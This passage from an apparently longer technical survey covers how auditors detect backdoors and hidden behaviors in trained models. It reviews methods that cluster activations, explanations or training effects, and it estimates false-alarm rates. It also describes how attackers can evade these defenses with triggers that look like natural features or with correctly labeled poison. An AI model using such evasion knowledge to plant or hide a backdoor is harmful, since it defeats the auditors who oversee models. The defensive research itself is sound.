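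It was hard to predict which layer would be clearest for detection. Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that excluded the trigger, to imitate an auditor who has never seen it. At layer 15, the best features still reached F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at layer 26 the best French score was 0.17. They also needed triggered prompts to identify those features among the thousands each autoencoder learned. An auditor without such prompts would have to cluster activations from several layers and could get a different number of groups from each.

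## Telling hidden behaviors from ordinary variation

Activations alone can't show whether a cluster reflects a hidden behavior, because ordinary features of the data also form clusters, and some of these features control a model's output just as a planted trigger would. In image classifiers, clustering has found serious weaknesses that nobody planted, as well as harmless groups such as handwritten sevens with a crossbar. To tell these apart, the auditor has to read the inputs in each cluster or experiment on the model. If three of 200 clusters reflect hidden behaviors, an auditor who wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary clusters will raise about ten false alarms and at most three true ones.

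### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

1. Methods that provably remove planted examples rely on knowing the structure of the clean data, for instance that it is roughly Gaussian.
2. Nobody has such a description of natural images.
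3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like an ordinary feature.
4. Some ordinary features already work as triggers in models trained on unaltered data.

To support the third premise, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" for pictures containing a hat. Every label was correct and the pictures were fairly realistic, so a detector would need some basis for flagging hats. For the fourth premise, they showed that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with its training data. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

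If the premises hold, every defense relies on some assumption, and an attacker who knows it can try to violate it. Defenses that cluster activations rely on poisoned and clean examples being separable in activation space. Others rely on the trigger being small, or on poisoned examples not helping a network classify clean ones.

The examples show that some backdoors resemble natural features, but not that most do. A trigger made of three Latin words in a fixed sequence, for example, hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. The argument also concerns where a behavior came from, which matters less to an auditor than what the model does. A classifier that a tennis ball can fool has a weakness worth reporting whether or not anyone planted it. The argument implies that an auditor needs some outside information, which the auditor can bring in as a trusted set, a clean related model or a judgment about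 which responses are acceptable.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it improves the network's output on other examples that contain it. Let g(k) be the average output on those examples when exactly k training examples have the feature. The strength is

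s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If p training examples contain the trigger and each network trains on a random share α of the data, the trigger is assumed to have greater strength at k = αp than any other feature found in p examples. The reasoning is that a network does badly on triggered inputs when trained without the poisoned examples and well when trained with them, so g must rise steeply somewhere. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defense to single out the planted one.

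To estimate strength without knowing the features, Khaddaj and colleagues train many networks on random subsets of the data. They then fit a weight w(z, i) for each pair of examples, which estimates how much including example i in training improves the output on example z. For a group G of p examples out of n, the estimated strength is

(1/p) Σ_{z in G} [ (1/p) Σ_{i in G} w(z, i) − (1/(n − p)) Σ_{i not in G} w(z, i) ].

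The detector looks for the group of examples where training on some members most improves the network's performance on the others, compared with training on examples outside the group. This is also a kind of clustering, but it groups examples by their effect on training instead of by their activations. Finding the best group exactly is computationally hard and requires knowing its size, p. The researchers therefore try several sizes, run a local search 1,000 times for each, and score every example by how often it appears in the resulting groups.

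The researchers tested the detector in eight experiments on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the training images poisoned. Its scores had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.96. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one experiment) and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was 83% to 85%, compared with 11% to 76% without a defense. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

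In the four experiments with mislabeled poison, Activation Clustering changed accuracy on triggered images by less than one percentage point. In two of them, 5% of the whole training set was poisoned, so poison would make up about a third of the target class. The method had separated poison well at that share on MNIST.

The strength assumption failed in one experiment at first. With 5% of the images poisoned, networks trained on half the data had already learned the backdoor completely, so one more poisoned example made no difference. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but an auditor would not have that information.

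The detector needs the training data and 100,000 trained networks for each experiment, so it is impractical for a large language model. It also looks for a single strongest feature, whereas an auditor may face several hidden behaviors of different strengths.

### Unlabeled subclasses

Hidden stratification occurs when a class contains unlabeled subclasses and a classifier does much worse on some of them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method that finds such subclasses by clustering the activations within each class.

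1. Reduce the last hidden layer's activations to two dimensions with UMAP, or to a single number that measures how far each example lies across the classifier's decision boundary.
2. Fit Gaussian mixtures with between two and ten components, and keep the number with the highest average silhouette.
3. Split each cluster into five, and keep any piece that has a better silhouette than before and contains enough points. GEORGE skips this step for one-dimensional data.

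GEORGE then trains a new classifier to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. Sohoni and colleagues added the splitting step because k-means and ordinary mixture models often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones.

The table shows how well the best-matching cluster captured subclasses on which the classifier did poorly. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster. At least 70% of training runs reached the figures in each row.

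| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 8, made artificially rare | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds photographed on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The clusters usually contained most of the subclass, but often many other images too. For the birds and blond men, GEORGE used a single number for each image, which mostly picks out images that the classifier got wrong. An auditor could not compute this number for open-ended prompts, because they have no correct label.

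The clustering discovered the biopsy group, which was not in the researchers' original subclass scheme. The classifier's AUROC for distinguishing benign from malignant lesions was 0.957 overall, but 0.875 when the benign lesions were ones that had needed a biopsy. In 60% of runs on digits, GEORGE also split the sevens into two clusters, one of which had many sevens with a crossbar. The biopsy group and the crossbar group both came from ordinary variation, and the clustering did not indicate whether one mattered more than the other.

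The silhouette score was also unreliable for choosing clusters. Activations from a separate, pretrained network gave clusters with a precision of 0.93 for blond men, and using them raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 54% to 87%. But their silhouette scores were lower, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected them.

### Clusters of explanations

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, clustered explanations of a classifier's answers instead of clustering its activations. For each image, they computed a relevance map, which divides the output score among the pixels by how much each contributed. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), shrinks these maps, links each to its most similar neighbors, and applies spectral clustering. The eigengap suggests how many clusters to inspect.

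One of the classifiers they examined was an older type that does not use a neural network. The eigenvalues for its maps of horse pictures had gaps after the third and fourth values, and the researchers identified four clusters. One corresponded to a horse and rider, and another to hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two both corresponded to a photographer's source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. One held portrait pictures and the other landscape pictures, so a single shortcut had split into two clusters. Clustering the pictures themselves did not reveal the shortcut, because the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group.

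The researchers had already noticed the source tag by looking at individual relevance maps. With SpRAy, they also discovered that a neural network recognized airplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. Padding in airplane pictures was usually plain blue because it continued the sky. Manual inspection of the maps for all 20 classes had not revealed the network's reliance on padding.

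Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that SpRAy works less well for rare or complicated features. When half the images of the digit 0 were red, the maps formed two clear clusters, but the method worked poorly when one group was much smaller than the other. Using the eigengap still requires judgment. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy, calls the number of clusters a critical decision.

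### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a trigger that works on a model trained normally on clean data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searched for them by optimizing small changes to the input until the model gave most inputs a chosen wrong label. The search found 315 in 56 downloaded models, with at least one in each. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the answer for 90% of test reviews. Many triggers also worked on other models trained on the same data, which suggests they exploit regularities in the data rather than flaws in one network.

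Tao and colleagues then tried Activation Clustering on sets of only clean images and on sets that also included images with these triggers. The silhouette scores for the two kinds of sets overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggered images. The researchers say this happens because natural backdoors use features the network has learned for ordinary images.

This result shows that an auditor cannot use the silhouette to decide which clusters deserve attention. The activations of triggered images may still be separable from the rest, because the silhouette was also low for a planted backdoor that k-means separated perfectly.

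### Testing a cluster

Reading the inputs and the model's responses is the simplest test, and it is enough if the inputs in a cluster share an obvious phrase or every response is strange. It can fail when the common property is hard to see. For example, an auditor reading a cluster of coding requests might not notice that the model's code contains security flaws. Sohoni and colleagues could identify the biopsy cases because the image records stated how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis.

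#### Effects on training

Exclusionary reclassification tests a cluster by training without it. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, instead ask whether training on one set of examples helps with another. Let ε(S) be the error on a set S after training on a random share of S, and ε(S | T) the error on S after training on the same share of S and T combined. T is incompatible with S if

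ε(S | T) ≥ ε(S),

so that adding T does not help with S. They prove that if clean and poisoned data are incompatible in this way, including all their subsets, then the smallest subset with the lowest possible error on itself is either all clean or all poisoned. Their algorithm approximates the search for such subsets.

1. Train a network on a random part of the current subset.
2. Select the examples with the lowest loss as the next subset, and repeat with smaller and smaller subsets.
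3. Set the final subset aside and start again on the remaining data.
4. Train one network on each subset. Each network votes for every subset on which it is right more than half the time, and its vote counts in proportion to the size of its own subset.
5. Keep the subsets that receive more than half of the total vote.

On CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, this reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. It did at least as well as the strongest-feature detector in six of the eight experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues, but worse in the other two, in which the attacker added the trigger to correctly labeled images without otherwise altering them. Training on such images may still help a network classify clean ones, which would violate the incompatibility assumption. In one of these two, with 10% of the data poisoned, accuracy on triggered images was 71%, compared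 with 85% for the strongest-feature detector.

The larger problem for an audit is that rare ordinary groups may also be incompatible with the rest of the data. For example, training on Korean sonnets probably does little to improve a model's answers about tax law. The vote would then reject the sonnets along with any hidden behavior, because it keeps only what the majority of the data supports.

#### Changing the input or the activations

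An auditor can also change a suspected cause and see whether the output changes. Cluster impurity does this by blurring images. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the source tag more directly. When they removed it from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer labeled the picture "horse", and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled that picture "horse". For a language model, the auditor could delete a phrase shared by a cluster's prompts and add it to other prompts.

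If the prompts share no obvious phrase, the auditor can change the activations instead. Delzer and Bender describe a method for removing an unwanted feature from an image classifier, which an auditor could adapt. Let q be 1 for prompts in the cluster and 0 for similar prompts outside it. The direction associated with the cluster is

v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

where a is the activation. Because q takes only two values, v is simply the difference between the two group means. After rescaling v to length one, the auditor replaces each activation by

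a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z),

where z is the mean of the comparison prompts. This gives every prompt the comparison group's average position along v. If the responses to the cluster's prompts become ordinary, the direction probably matters to the behavior. Adding the original difference to ordinary prompts should then produce the behavior. A random shift of the same length serves as a control.

The comparison prompts should match the cluster in topic, or v will reflect the topic as well as the trigger. A small cluster also gives a poor estimate of the direction. With a separation of 6 and uniform noise in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about 0.68 for 100 triggered prompts and 0.28 for ten.

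Neither outcome of the test is conclusive. Ordinary clusters can pass, because shifting activations toward a cluster of Korean prompts might well make the model answer in Korean. A real trigger can also fail, as when suppressing one accurate detector of Gaperon's French trigger had almost no effect. The test can show that a cluster's direction affects the output, but a person still has to judge whether that effect is a hidden behavior.

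### Three hidden behaviors among 200 clusters

Suppose an audit returns 200 clusters and the model has three hidden behaviors, each in its own cluster. Reading ten prompts and responses from every cluster means reading 2,000 pairs, which takes about 33 hours at one minute per pair. The auditor can't safely stop early, because the number of behaviors is unknown. An auditor who read a random half of the clusters would have a 12% chance of covering all three behaviors.

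Suppose also that the reviewer flags each hidden behavior with 90% probability. The table shows how the results depend on how often the reviewer wrongly flags an ordinary cluster.

| Ordinary clusters wrongly flagged | False alarms | Hidden behaviors flagged | Share of flagged clusters that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 58% |
| 5% | 9.9 | 2.7 | 22% |
| 20% | 39.4 | 2.7 | 6% |

The number of flagged clusters is weak evidence of the number of hidden behaviors. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer would flag about 13 clusters on average. If the model had no hidden behaviors, the average would be 10, and the count would often vary by three through chance alone.

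A 90% detection rate is also optimistic for impure clusters. Suppose the reviewer needs to see at least three triggered prompts among the ten to notice a pattern. The chance of this is 97% if 54% of the cluster's prompts are triggered, which is the precision GEORGE reached for the rare digit. It falls to 15% if only 14% are triggered, which is GEORGE's precision for blond men.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. The auditor might read 50 more prompts from each of the 13 flagged clusters, or test whether shifting activations changes the model's responses. If this check keeps 90% of the real behaviors and rejects 90% of the false alarms, the final list will have, on average, about 2.4 real behaviors and one false alarm. But if the two checks' errors are independent, there is only a 53% chance that all three real behaviors pass both.
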